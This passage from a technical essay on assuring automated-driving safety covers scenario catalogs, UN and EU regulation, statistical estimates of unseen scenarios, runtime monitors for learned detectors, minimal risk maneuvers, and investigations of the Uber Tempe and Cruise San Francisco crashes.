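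The safety argument then compares the behavior that society and the law require, the behavior that engineers specified, and what the car does on the road. Suppose the car has to yield to anyone about to step onto a crossing, and the engineers specify this as "anyone within 1 m of the curb". A jogger 2 m from the curb will be on the road in under a second, so the specification does not fully meet the requirement. If the car overlooks a person standing at the curb, it violates the specification. The argument needs separate evidence that the specification meets the requirement and that the car meets the specification, and it also has to address possible counterarguments.

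Galbas and colleagues write that this approach makes it possible to "convincingly prove" the safety of an automated driving system, but the open problems they list support a more modest conclusion. The argumentation concepts are not fully formalized, and the researchers tried their methods for specifying behavior on only a few example scenarios. Testing every combination of critical factors would exceed any realistic budget. No method yet exists for combining the risks of many scenarios into a figure for the whole ODD, which is much the same problem that made the PEGASUS partners give up on a single safety number.

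Updates are another difficulty. New traffic rules or new kinds of road users will change the ODD, and repeating every test each time would make the product uneconomical. Galbas and colleagues therefore want developers to renew only the evidence affected by a change. This is hard with a learned component because any retraining can alter its behavior in situations unrelated to the update.

### Simulated sensors and hidden pedestrians

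PEGASUS had no accepted measure of how closely a simulated sensor must match a real one. SET Level, a sister project that ran from March 2019 to October 2022, worked on simulation for city traffic. Its partners set the required level of model detail according to the test. Fraunhofer LBF's *Simulation-based development and testing makes Level 4 and 5 vehicles particularly safe* gives the example of route planning, which needs only a simple model of the car's motion, while a test of sudden swerving or a loss of brake fluid needs a much more complex one. RWTH Aachen's *SET Level* adds that the project also modeled road users who break the rules, because simulating only those who follow them would overstate how well the car performs.

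VVM had a method for choosing which sensor effects to simulate. *Application of SET Level results in the VVMethods Project* (Galbas, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) shows a sample table of causes for a laser scanner missing an object. Experts rate each cause from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs in the ODD and again for how much it affects the system, then add the two ratings. Poor reflection from parts of the object gets 9 + 4 = 13, and absorption by particles in the air gets 8 + 9 = 17, so absorption matters more to the simulation. A drawback of adding the ratings is that a constant but harmless effect (10 + 1) scores the same as a disastrous one that almost never occurs (1 + 10).

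The two projects also used simulation to find out why situations become dangerous. Recordings alone can be misleading. For example, if drivers slow down on streets lined with parked vans, those streets may look no more dangerous than open ones, even though the vans hide children. In a simulator, engineers can add or remove the vans while keeping everything else the same, including the car's speed, so any difference in danger is due to the vans. The 2022 presentation by Galbas and colleagues, which uses hidden road users as its example, assumes that the number of such dangerous phenomena is limited and that every relevant one eventually leaves traces in a growing collection of data.

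### Evidence for a pedestrian detector

VVM treated a learned component like any other part of the system and did not settle what evidence such a component needs. Another German project, KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI"), ran from 2019 to 2022 and used pedestrian detection as its example. Its partners listed known weaknesses of neural networks, such as high confidence in wrong answers, and looked for countermeasures and ways to measure whether they worked. The results were meant as evidence in a safety argument.

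The project relied heavily on computer-generated street scenes. These come with exact labels, even for hidden details such as a child's feet behind a suitcase, because the program sets the position of everything it draws. Developers can also move the child back one metre at a time, with everything else unchanged, to find where the detector fails to detect her. In real recordings, children at different distances usually also differ in clothing and background.

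A detector may react to something peculiar to the generated images, which weakens this evidence. If it misses 2% of simulated children and 6% of real ones, the simulated tests may still show that occlusion matters more than rain, but the developers can't use the 2% figure in a safety argument. They need enough real images to check both the miss rate and the ranking of causes.

### Collisions that a careful driver could prevent

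Even with good evidence, engineers have to decide which collisions count as failures. Japan's SAKURA project, funded by the economy ministry, worked with the country's carmakers on the criterion that a car should avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Engineers can judge what is foreseeable from recorded traffic and what is preventable from a model of a competent, careful driver.

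UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for systems that keep a car in its lane, contains such a driver model. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). In the earlier cut-in example, the gap closes at 8.3 m/s. It shrinks by 3.3 m while the driver judges the risk, another 6.3 m before braking starts, 4.5 m while the braking builds up and 2.4 m after that. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 17 m when the cut-in becomes recognizable.

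By this standard, a crash after a cut-in at 25 m is a failure and one at 10 m is not. But an automated car that responds within half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² could handle a gap of 8.5 m. That car could have an avoidable crash at 10 m and still pass, so the standard works better as a minimum than as a target.

ISO 34502, published in 2022, made this approach part of an international framework for testing automated driving on limited-access highways. It sorts critical scenarios by whether the danger comes from perception, other traffic or control of the vehicle. This fills a gap in PEGASUS, whose filters for recorded traffic could not find dangers that the automated car itself creates. Under ISO 34502, engineers can start from the sensor and ask what would make it fail, such as low sun behind a truck.

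The EU-funded SUNRISE project (2022–2025) focused on connecting scenario databases developed in different countries. Testers describe the ODD, request matching scenarios from several databases and choose concrete values. They then assign each test to a simulator, a track or a road, and check how much of the ODD the results cover. Shared access saves work, but the databases also need compatible definitions. If a cut-in by a motorcycle is filed under "cut-in" in one database and under "motorcycle" in another, a tester who combines the two databases may count the same event as two types of scenario.

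### From guidelines to a UN regulation

Regulators adopted the idea of combining several kinds of evidence. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* describes the UN's New Assessment/Test Method, published in February 2021, as a catalog of scenarios with five ways to validate a system: simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer, and monitoring after the car is on sale. DGITM (2023), the French government's transport directorate, says that the auditors also assess whether the manufacturer's scenarios are complete. The catalog should include reasonably foreseeable unsafe behavior, such as a driver going the wrong way, although the car need not avoid every resulting collision.

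EU law already had a version of scenario-based testing for fully automated vehicles. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), engineers derive nominal, critical and failure scenarios from the ODD. Nominal scenarios involve ordinary driving, critical scenarios involve imminent danger, and failure scenarios involve a fault in part of the system. If the ODD includes a bus stop, these might be a waiting bus, a child running out in front of the bus, and a camera that stops working as the car passes.

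On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted global rules for automated driving systems. The rules have two versions because countries approve cars differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

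Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) predicted that it would take effect in about a month, but a notice dated July 30 (United Nations, 2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The global technical regulation binds a country only once that country writes it into its own law. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft, the law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not do so. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, on July 30 China published its own mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

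According to Sidley, a manufacturer has to describe the ODD's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users. It also has to submit a safety case, run an audited safety management system and report relevant incidents after launch. Gardner (2026), a lawyer's summary of the adopted text, adds that the system must respond appropriately in normal, critical and failure scenarios and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Simulation alone is not enough to demonstrate this.

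The authority can check these claims with its own tests. According to a European Commission proposal from April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the choice of scenarios depends on the system, its ODD and the safety case. Assessors may consult the manufacturer's safety claims when choosing scenarios, which lets them test a doubtful claim directly. But if they take all their scenarios from the safety case, they will not test for anything the manufacturer overlooked.

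The rules contain no numerical pass mark for safety. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, supported adopting them but objected that the draft did not define "sufficient" validation and that there is no agreed way to measure a competent and careful driver. The objection is fair, since two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same safety case. But the Alliance acknowledges that how to measure such a driver is still being researched, so a precise number chosen in 2026 might have been wrong. For now, manufacturers have to propose and defend their own limits, such as one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters.

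### Estimating what the catalog lacks

VVM's safety argument includes a check that recorded driving contains no new, unknown scenario. Statistics can help with this check. Suppose a manufacturer has recorded 10,000 encounters and sorted them into types, and 40 of the types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type is

P(new type) ≈ n₁/N = 40/10,000 = 0.4%

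where n₁ is the number of types seen once and N is the number of encounters. To see why, take one encounter out of the collection at random and treat it as the next one. Its type is missing from the remaining 9,999 only if it occurred exactly once, and 40 of the 10,000 encounters fit that description.

The estimate is uncertain, because another sample of the same size could easily contain 30 or 50 types seen only once. It also holds only if the next encounter comes from the same traffic as the recorded ones, so 10,000 encounters recorded in a dry summer are a poor basis for estimates about the first snowfall.

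A more basic problem is that the result depends on what counts as a type. These illustrative figures could all describe the same 10,000 encounters:

| Two encounters are the same type if they share | Types seen once | Estimated chance of a new type |
|---|---|---|
| a pedestrian ahead | 0 | 0% |
| road layout, the pedestrian's movement and what hides the pedestrian | 40 | 0.4% |
| all of these plus lighting, rain and the pedestrian's height | 700 | 7% |
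| exact positions and speeds | 10,000 | 100% |

A manufacturer could reduce the estimate from 0.4% to zero without any more driving by merging the 40 types into one called "other". An authority that relies on the estimate should therefore require manufacturers to define the types before they collect the data.

Ideally, a type would contain only encounters that the system handles equally well, so that one test could represent them all. But with a learned detector, nobody knows in advance which differences between encounters will affect its performance.

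The French directorate faced the same tension when it considered a finite list of scenarios. DGITM (2025) recommends describing scenarios broadly enough that a short list covers a wide range of situations. This keeps the list manageable, but each scenario then includes more variation that a single test will miss.

### Why rare types can dominate the risk

A 0.4% chance may sound small enough to ignore. But the total risk also depends on how likely a crash is in each type of encounter:

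risk per encounter = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₖrₖ

Each type of encounter contributes p × r to the crash rate, where p is the probability of the type and r is the probability of a crash when it occurs. Suppose engineers have tested the known types so well that the car crashes only once per million of those encounters, but it crashes once per thousand encounters of an unseen type. The known types then contribute 0.996 × 0.000001, or about one crash per million encounters. The unseen types, which make up 0.4% of encounters, contribute 0.004 × 0.001, or four crashes per million encounters, which is 80% of the total.

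More testing of the known types could prevent at most a fifth of these crashes. For the unseen types to cause as few crashes as the known ones, the manufacturer would have to cut the chance of encountering a new type from 0.4% to 0.1% and make the car handle the newly found types well. If that chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded encounters, which is plausible when there are many rare types, the manufacturer would need 16 times as many encounters, or 160,000.

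The figure of one crash per thousand is only an assumption, and it can't be derived from the Good–Turing estimate. Many unfamiliar encounters are harmless, and a cautious car may handle them by slowing down. However, engineers have no test results for types of encounter they haven't seen, so they can't assume the car will handle them as well as the cases they tested.

### Looking beyond recorded and imagined cases

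The main objection to all these methods is that testing from a catalog covers only scenarios that someone has recorded or imagined. Even if every relevant danger eventually leaves traces in the data, as VVM assumes, those traces may not appear until after the first fatal accident.

One way to extend scenario-based testing is to generate scenarios. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, a French study, starts from the EU's scenarios, most of which involve the automated car and one other road user, and adds vehicles that hide someone or block the car's maneuver. A car that can handle a crossing pedestrian and can also overtake a parked van may still fail when the pedestrian steps out from behind the van. Generated scenarios can include such combinations even if nobody has recorded them. However, they can only combine elements that someone put into the generator,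 so a program with only cars, vans and pedestrians can't produce a scenario with a chair left on the street to reserve a parking space.

The UN rules require monitoring of cars in service, which can find situations that nobody included in a test program. However, a car must first encounter the situation on a public road, and the monitoring system must detect it. For example, a report triggered by hard braking will not record a pedestrian whom the detector missed and the car passed half a metre away.

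Releasing cars in stages limits the harm while the manufacturer learns. With the figures above, 20 cars with 50 encounters each per day meet about four unseen types of encounter daily, and these cause a crash about once every 250 days. With 2,000 cars, a crash happens about every two and a half days. The small fleet gives engineers time to find the new types and correct the car's behavior before most of the crashes happen. But this works only if they expand the fleet in response to what they find, and driving in one sunny city reveals little about how the cars handle snow.

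Results from service also include encounters that no catalog lists, in proportion to how often they occur. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo compared 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel with human crash rates in the same cities. The robotaxis had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. This is strong evidence about injuries on those streets, although it comes from the company itself and combines several versions of the software. The distance is too short to measure deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over it at the average American rate, and even zero robotaxi deaths would therefore be weak evidence of a lower rate.

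## How a system detects that it has left its domain

A robotaxi fleet's crash record applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove, and defining those conditions as an ODD does not keep a car within them. A driver may use a system where the manual advises against it, as happened before several Tesla crashes, or fog may form during a trip. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* therefore treats a safety case as incomplete until developers can ensure that the system will stay within its ODD. They can set rules outside the vehicle, measure the conditions around it, or check whether its inputs resemble the training data.

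### Rules outside the vehicle

A robotaxi operator can decide before each trip whether the car may drive. The dispatch software needs a map of approved roads, a clock and a weather feed. It rejects the trip if the route leaves the map, the service hours are over or the forecast exceeds the ODD's limits.

Such rules are easy to test and also limit what the camera will see. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) confined a drone to a small part of an airfield, where they could expect its images to have a uniform background.

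However, a forecast covers a whole district, and a map shows the road as it was when someone surveyed it. In the earlier example, neither would reveal the water under the railway bridge, because the sun is out and the road is approved.

### Checks on measured conditions

Torens and colleagues also checked conditions during the flight. Their drone, which stood in for an air taxi that must not land on people, carried a camera and a person detector. The detector's ODD allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and a camera within 10 degrees of vertical. A program compared the drone's sensor readings with these limits and marked the detections as untrustworthy if any reading was outside them. Satellite navigation gives the height above a mathematical model of the Earth, so the program had to subtract the height of the terrain to get the height above the ground.

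The researchers made twelve flights, most of them over mannequins and several deliberately outside the ODD. In 587 randomly chosen images, the detector found 51% of the people, and 74% of its detections were correct. When the researchers counted only images taken inside the ODD, these figures rose to 87% and 96%. The size of the improvement depends on how much of the flying was outside the ODD, and the detector still missed 13% of the people in the images taken inside it.

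For the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera vertical, so checks on altitude, speed and camera angle could not detect the blur. Such checks cover only conditions that engineers thought to measure and had a sensor for.

### An out-of-distribution score, step by step

An out-of-distribution score measures how unusual an input is compared with the training data, whether or not the input is inside the ODD. Torens and colleagues used a simple version:

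1. Reduce every training image to four numbers between 0 and 1. Brightness is the average gray value, and saturation is the average strength of the colors. Entropy measures how evenly the pixels are spread over the 256 shades of gray, so it is low for images with little contrast. The edge measure is the share of pixels at which a filter finds a sharp change.
2. Fit a smooth curve, called a beta distribution, to the training values of each number.
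3. Choose a cutoff that excludes the extremes, such as the lowest and highest 1%.
4. In operation, calculate the same four numbers for each new image and reject it if any of them is beyond its cutoff.

The tape hardly changed brightness, saturation or entropy. But the edge measure never exceeded 0.01 with the tape on, and it never fell below 0.1 in the comparison images. Any cutoff between these values would have separated the two groups perfectly.

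With a slightly dirty windshield, the two groups would overlap, and engineers would have to choose between false alarms and misses. The score also can't flag a pedestrian in an unusual costume if the image has ordinary brightness, color, contrast and edges. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes gaps caused by missing or wrong data from those caused by poor learning. A score based only on the training images can't detect the second kind, where the model learned badly from adequate data.

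### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a car spends 1 minute in 1,000 outside its domain, always because of a dirty windshield. In 100,000 minutes of driving, it is outside for 100 minutes and inside for 99,900. A monitor that catches 95% of the minutes outside raises 95 correct alarms. If it also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other minutes, that adds 999. The share of alarms that are right is

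95/(95 + 999) ≈ 9%

Moving the cutoff changes all of these figures. The values below are illustrative:

| Reject images with an edge measure below | Minutes outside caught | False alarms in other minutes | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 60% | 0.1% | 38% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.08 | 99% | 5% | 2% |

With the middle cutoff, a car driven ten hours a day has about six false alarms daily. A driver who gets that many will probably start to ignore them. To catch 95% of the minutes outside the domain and have half its alarms be right, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm every 1,050 minutes.

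Information from outside the vehicle can help. On a muddy road where the car spends 1 minute in 10 outside its domain, 91% of the same monitor's alarms are correct. Engineers could therefore require stronger evidence to raise an alarm on clean, dry roads than on muddy ones.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues proposed a framework that classifies monitors by what they check, and tested it on the runway detector described earlier. An ODD monitor checks the operating conditions, which in this test were the aircraft's position and orientation. An out-of-distribution monitor checks the image, here using the same four numbers as Torens and colleagues. An "out-of-model-scope" monitor checks the model's internal values or output for signs that the model is making an error.

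To build the last of these, the researchers recorded values from the detector's final layer whenever it found a runway correctly in the training images. They grouped similar values and drew a box around each group by setting a minimum and a maximum for every value. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection whose values are outside all the boxes.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of them, meaning that it missed the runway, located it too imprecisely or reported one where there was none. These are the results as percentages of all images:

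| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the errors, and they mostly caught different ones. They also rejected so many correct outputs that Dario and colleagues consider the system's availability too low for safety-critical use.

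The safety benefit is also smaller than it looks, because most of it comes from rejecting so many images. The three monitors together accepted 59.2% of the images, and the detector was wrong on 17.7% of those, compared with 20.2% without monitors. The rejected images on which the detector was wrong made up 9.7% of all images, but rejecting the same number at random would have caught 8.2%. The out-of-model-scope monitor was the most selective: the detector was wrong on 38% of the images it rejected. For each of the other two, the figure was about 22%, barely above the detector's overall error rate. This figure is an incomplete measure of the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the ODD even when the detector gets them right.

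The out-of-distribution monitor rejected far more images when they were artificially degraded. It rejected almost every image with even mild noise, although the detector was right on 68% of them. But with medium frosted-glass blur, it caught only about a sixth of the detector's errors.

Unfamiliar images are thus a rather poor guide to errors, but a monitor can learn to predict the errors directly. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained such a monitor on everyday photos, each labeled by whether a detector had missed anyone in it. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general image model trained without labels, and raises an alarm if the two don't match.

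The detector found 64.3% of the people in all the test photos. In the photos that the monitor accepted, it found 84.5%, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%. With three standard out-of-distribution scores in place of the monitor, it found only about 65%. In rain, snow and fog, the new monitor's advantage was smaller than in ordinary photos. The detector found 71.4% of the people with the monitor and 68.3% with the best of the standard scores.

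### Handing over, slowing down and stopping

The right response to an ODD exit depends on how much time is left. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 130 km/h covers 361 m in that time. A map can give that much warning before an approved motorway ends, but a camera can't warn of a fog bank that early. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes monitors that learn to predict from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its ODD.

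In the braking example, the driver is already driving, so the car can only show that pedestrian braking is unavailable. The engineers should also keep the system from switching on and off every few seconds near a limit. They could set it to turn off when visibility falls below 100 m and turn on again only above 130 m.

A self-driving car may be able to continue under tighter limits. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a "restricted operational domain", which shrinks when part of the system degrades. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes the design, in which health monitors report the state of the system and a manager program works out the current restrictions. Another monitor checks whether the car complies with them, and a supervisor program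 selects the operating mode, such as an emergency maneuver.

For example, suppose an automated car uses the pedestrian detector on a wet road, and dirt cuts its detection range d from 31 m to 20 m. With the earlier assumptions of a delay t of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration a of 4 m/s², the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at ≈ 10.8 m/s

The car can continue at up to 39 km/h instead of 50, but only if it can estimate how much the dirt has shortened its detection range. This is harder than detecting that a camera has failed completely. Colwell's *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* also describes a proof of concept built at the University of Waterloo.

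If no restricted domain fits and nobody can take over, the car has to stop. SAE J3016 defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car reaches this condition by performing a "minimal risk maneuver". *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) argues that a car needs a hierarchy of such conditions for different degrees of degradation. A car with a dirty camera might still reach a parking lot, while one that has lost all its sensors may have to stop in its lane.

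### When stopping is unsafe

Suppose the car brakes at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h, with another car 10 m behind it whose driver takes 1.2 seconds to react. The second car travels 17 m before it starts to brake, so it hits the first car even if it then brakes just as hard. If the first car slows at only 3 m/s², it needs 32 m to stop. The second car, still braking at 8 m/s², needs 29 m including the reaction distance, so they don't collide. Gentle braking would be the wrong choice, though, if the car is stopping because its sensors can no longer detect what is ahead.

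*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation by some of its authors in which a remotely driven car loses its connection and brakes in a straight line on a city street. They judged this response unsafe under their assumptions about the traffic behind. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites separate work showing that the timing of the maneuver and how the car stops both affect safety after a fault.

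Brettin and colleagues also describe an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD. A remote operator guides it through, but the connection fails halfway. The car's own driving system was not designed for the site, so the car may hit a worker or brake so hard that someone runs into it. Brettin and colleagues propose letting the car enter only where a dedicated onboard system can bring it to an adequate minimal risk condition. That makes the ability to stop safely part of the ODD, and engineers have to check it before the car enters.

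Because an air taxi can't simply stop, Torens and colleagues suggest that it could hover and look again, ask a pilot for help or fly to another landing site. They also point out that false alarms become dangerous once these options run out, for instance if someone deliberately triggers false alarms at several landing sites at once.

### Requirements for the monitor itself

For the dirty windshield, the engineers might write this requirement:

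*Within two seconds after dirt reduces the detection range below 31 m, the monitor reports it in at least 95% of cases, with at most one false alarm per 100 hours of driving.*

To show this with 95% confidence, they need 59 independent cases of dirt with no misses and about 300 hours of driving with no false alarms. They also have to decide which kinds of dirt to include, such as mud, salt or insects, and any list may be incomplete in the same way as the ODD.

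Engineers normally base checks for whether a system has left its domain on a failure model, which describes how a fault in one part spreads through the system. Four of the ten people interviewed by Heyn and colleagues could see only what went into the learned component and what came out. One of them could not tell whether a wrong action came from classification, planning or execution. Another pointed out that if the monitor is safety-critical and the model is not, engineers have to keep the model's software from interfering with the monitor.

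Even a monitor with good requirements may fail when the model does. In the landing study, the strongest noise made the detector wrong on 81.6% of images, and the out-of-model-scope monitor caught only about 6% of those errors. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the monitor depends on the model, so whatever disturbs the model also disturbs the monitor. They therefore recommend rejecting clearly unusual images first.

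Using a separate model such as DINO reduces this dependence, but the monitor can still learn errors from the labels. If labelers never drew boxes around wheelchair users, a photo in which the detector misses one counts as a success in the monitor's training data, and the monitor learns to accept such misses.

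## What investigations of three kinds of driving accident found

After a serious accident, investigators can often reconstruct, to within a tenth of a second, what an automated car's software detected and did. Engineers can use these findings to ask whether the system would have behaved safely if it had met its requirements perfectly. If it would have, the system failed to meet its requirements, for instance because a detector missed too many people. Otherwise, the requirements were incomplete or wrong.

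Whether an accident reveals a specification gap depends on which requirements engineers consider. A car that perfectly met the goal "do not injure pedestrians" would never injure one, so no accident could reveal a gap in a requirement that general. The question is useful only for requirements specific enough to test, such as which paths the software must predict for a person on the road. Companies rarely publish these requirements, so outsiders have to infer them from investigators' descriptions of the design.

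### Tempe: a pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car, a Volvo SUV, had an automated driving system that Uber was still developing. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash.

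The car was inside its ODD. Uber allowed testing on mapped city and rural roads at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), by day or night and in most weather. The road was dry and had street lights. The timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) begins 5.6 seconds before impact, when the radar first detected the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
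|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays in place |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays in place |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays in place |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays in place, partly in the car's lane |
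| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman early, but the software kept predicting the wrong path for her. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. After each change, it therefore had no record that she had been walking steadily across the road.

The software also predicted paths from typical goals, such as a vehicle following its lane. It gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still have used the pedestrian's measured speed to predict that she would cross, but only while it continuously classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

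At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as needing to brake harder than 7 m/s², or to increase braking faster than 5 m/s² per second, to avoid a collision. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator had a chance to take over, but it did not alert her. Afterwards it could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Since it was too late for that, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

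Removing the delay alone would not have saved her. The car was about 22 m away and moving at 19.3 m/s when the delay began. Braking at 7 m/s², it needed 27 m to stop, even if the brakes reached full force at once. With Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, a rough calculation gives an impact speed of 50 to 55 km/h. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in 21 m if the brakes had reached full force at once.

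Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the collision, but Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system began to brake 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software had recognized the emergency. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to get out of its way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the benefit, but it still suggests that Uber's restrictions on braking mattered a great deal.

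There is strong evidence that Uber's software had a specification gap, meaning that it could meet its requirements perfectly and still behave unsafely. The rules for goals, tracking history and braking all worked as designed, but together they produced unsafe behavior. Uber also knew that people crossed the road outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators regularly encountered such pedestrians, and the operators' training included motorized dummies that crossed the same way.

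But perception also failed. If the software had classified the woman as a pedestrian from the start, it would have kept her tracking history and might have predicted her crossing. The car would then have had time to stop, because it needed to begin braking only a little over two seconds before impact to stay within Uber's braking limits. Perfect classification would probably have prevented the collision even with the rules unchanged, though this is less certain because the NTSB describes such a prediction only as possible.

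In ISO 21448's terms, the accident involved both a performance insufficiency in classification and a specification insufficiency in the rules that used its output. The second seems more serious, because developers have to expect classification errors, and these rules made the car safe only if the classifier made none. The timeline doesn't show why the classification was so unstable. One possibility is that Uber's labeling guideline was unclear about people pushing bicycles.

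Uber replayed the crash in simulation with its software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly at 88 m, predicted her crossing and braked in time. By then Uber had changed the software to allow for jaywalking, keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and brake without the earlier delay. Because classification had improved too, the simulation can't show which change would have been enough.

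The NTSB's official probable cause was instead the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to counter automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works). The NTSB attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

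The answer changes if the system includes the operator. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity, so the car and operator together would probably have been safe if she had done her job perfectly. But her job was to watch a mostly reliable machine alone for long periods. Uber had put two people in each car until the fall of 2017. The finding about the operator doesn't rule out a gap in the software's specification, since she was there to compensate for such gaps.

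### San Francisco: moving with a person under the car

On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was driving through an intersection in San Francisco with nobody inside. A pedestrian crossing against the signal had passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one. A human-driven Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 12 km/h.

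Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with much of the technical one blacked out. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines the two reports into one timeline and recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favorably as possible.

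Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Just before the impact, the woman was lying so close to the car that its laser scanners could detect only her raised leg. The software therefore had the wrong position for her and recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact of this kind, but it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact.

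The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept the software from recognizing this. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. It stopped the car because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. According to Quinn Emanuel, the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m).

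These problems call for different corrections:

| Problem | Type |
|---|---|
| The software placed the woman at the car's side instead of in front | Perception and tracking error |
| It did not recognize her legs under the car | Perception and tracking error |
| The map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place | Data error |
| The car could move after hitting a person without first establishing where that person was | Missing requirement |

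The last row is an inference, because Cruise blacked out most of the description of its collision rules. Koopman draws the corresponding lesson that a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user nearby, including anyone under the car, is unambiguous.

If the software had located the impact correctly, Cruise's existing rules would have called for an emergency stop, and the car would probably not have dragged her. On this evidence, software that met its requirements perfectly would have prevented the second part of the accident. Cruise gave a similar account when it recalled the software. According to *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary from the federal vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, Cruise said that the car might pull over when this was "not the desired post-collision response", and that the updated software would have kept it stationary.

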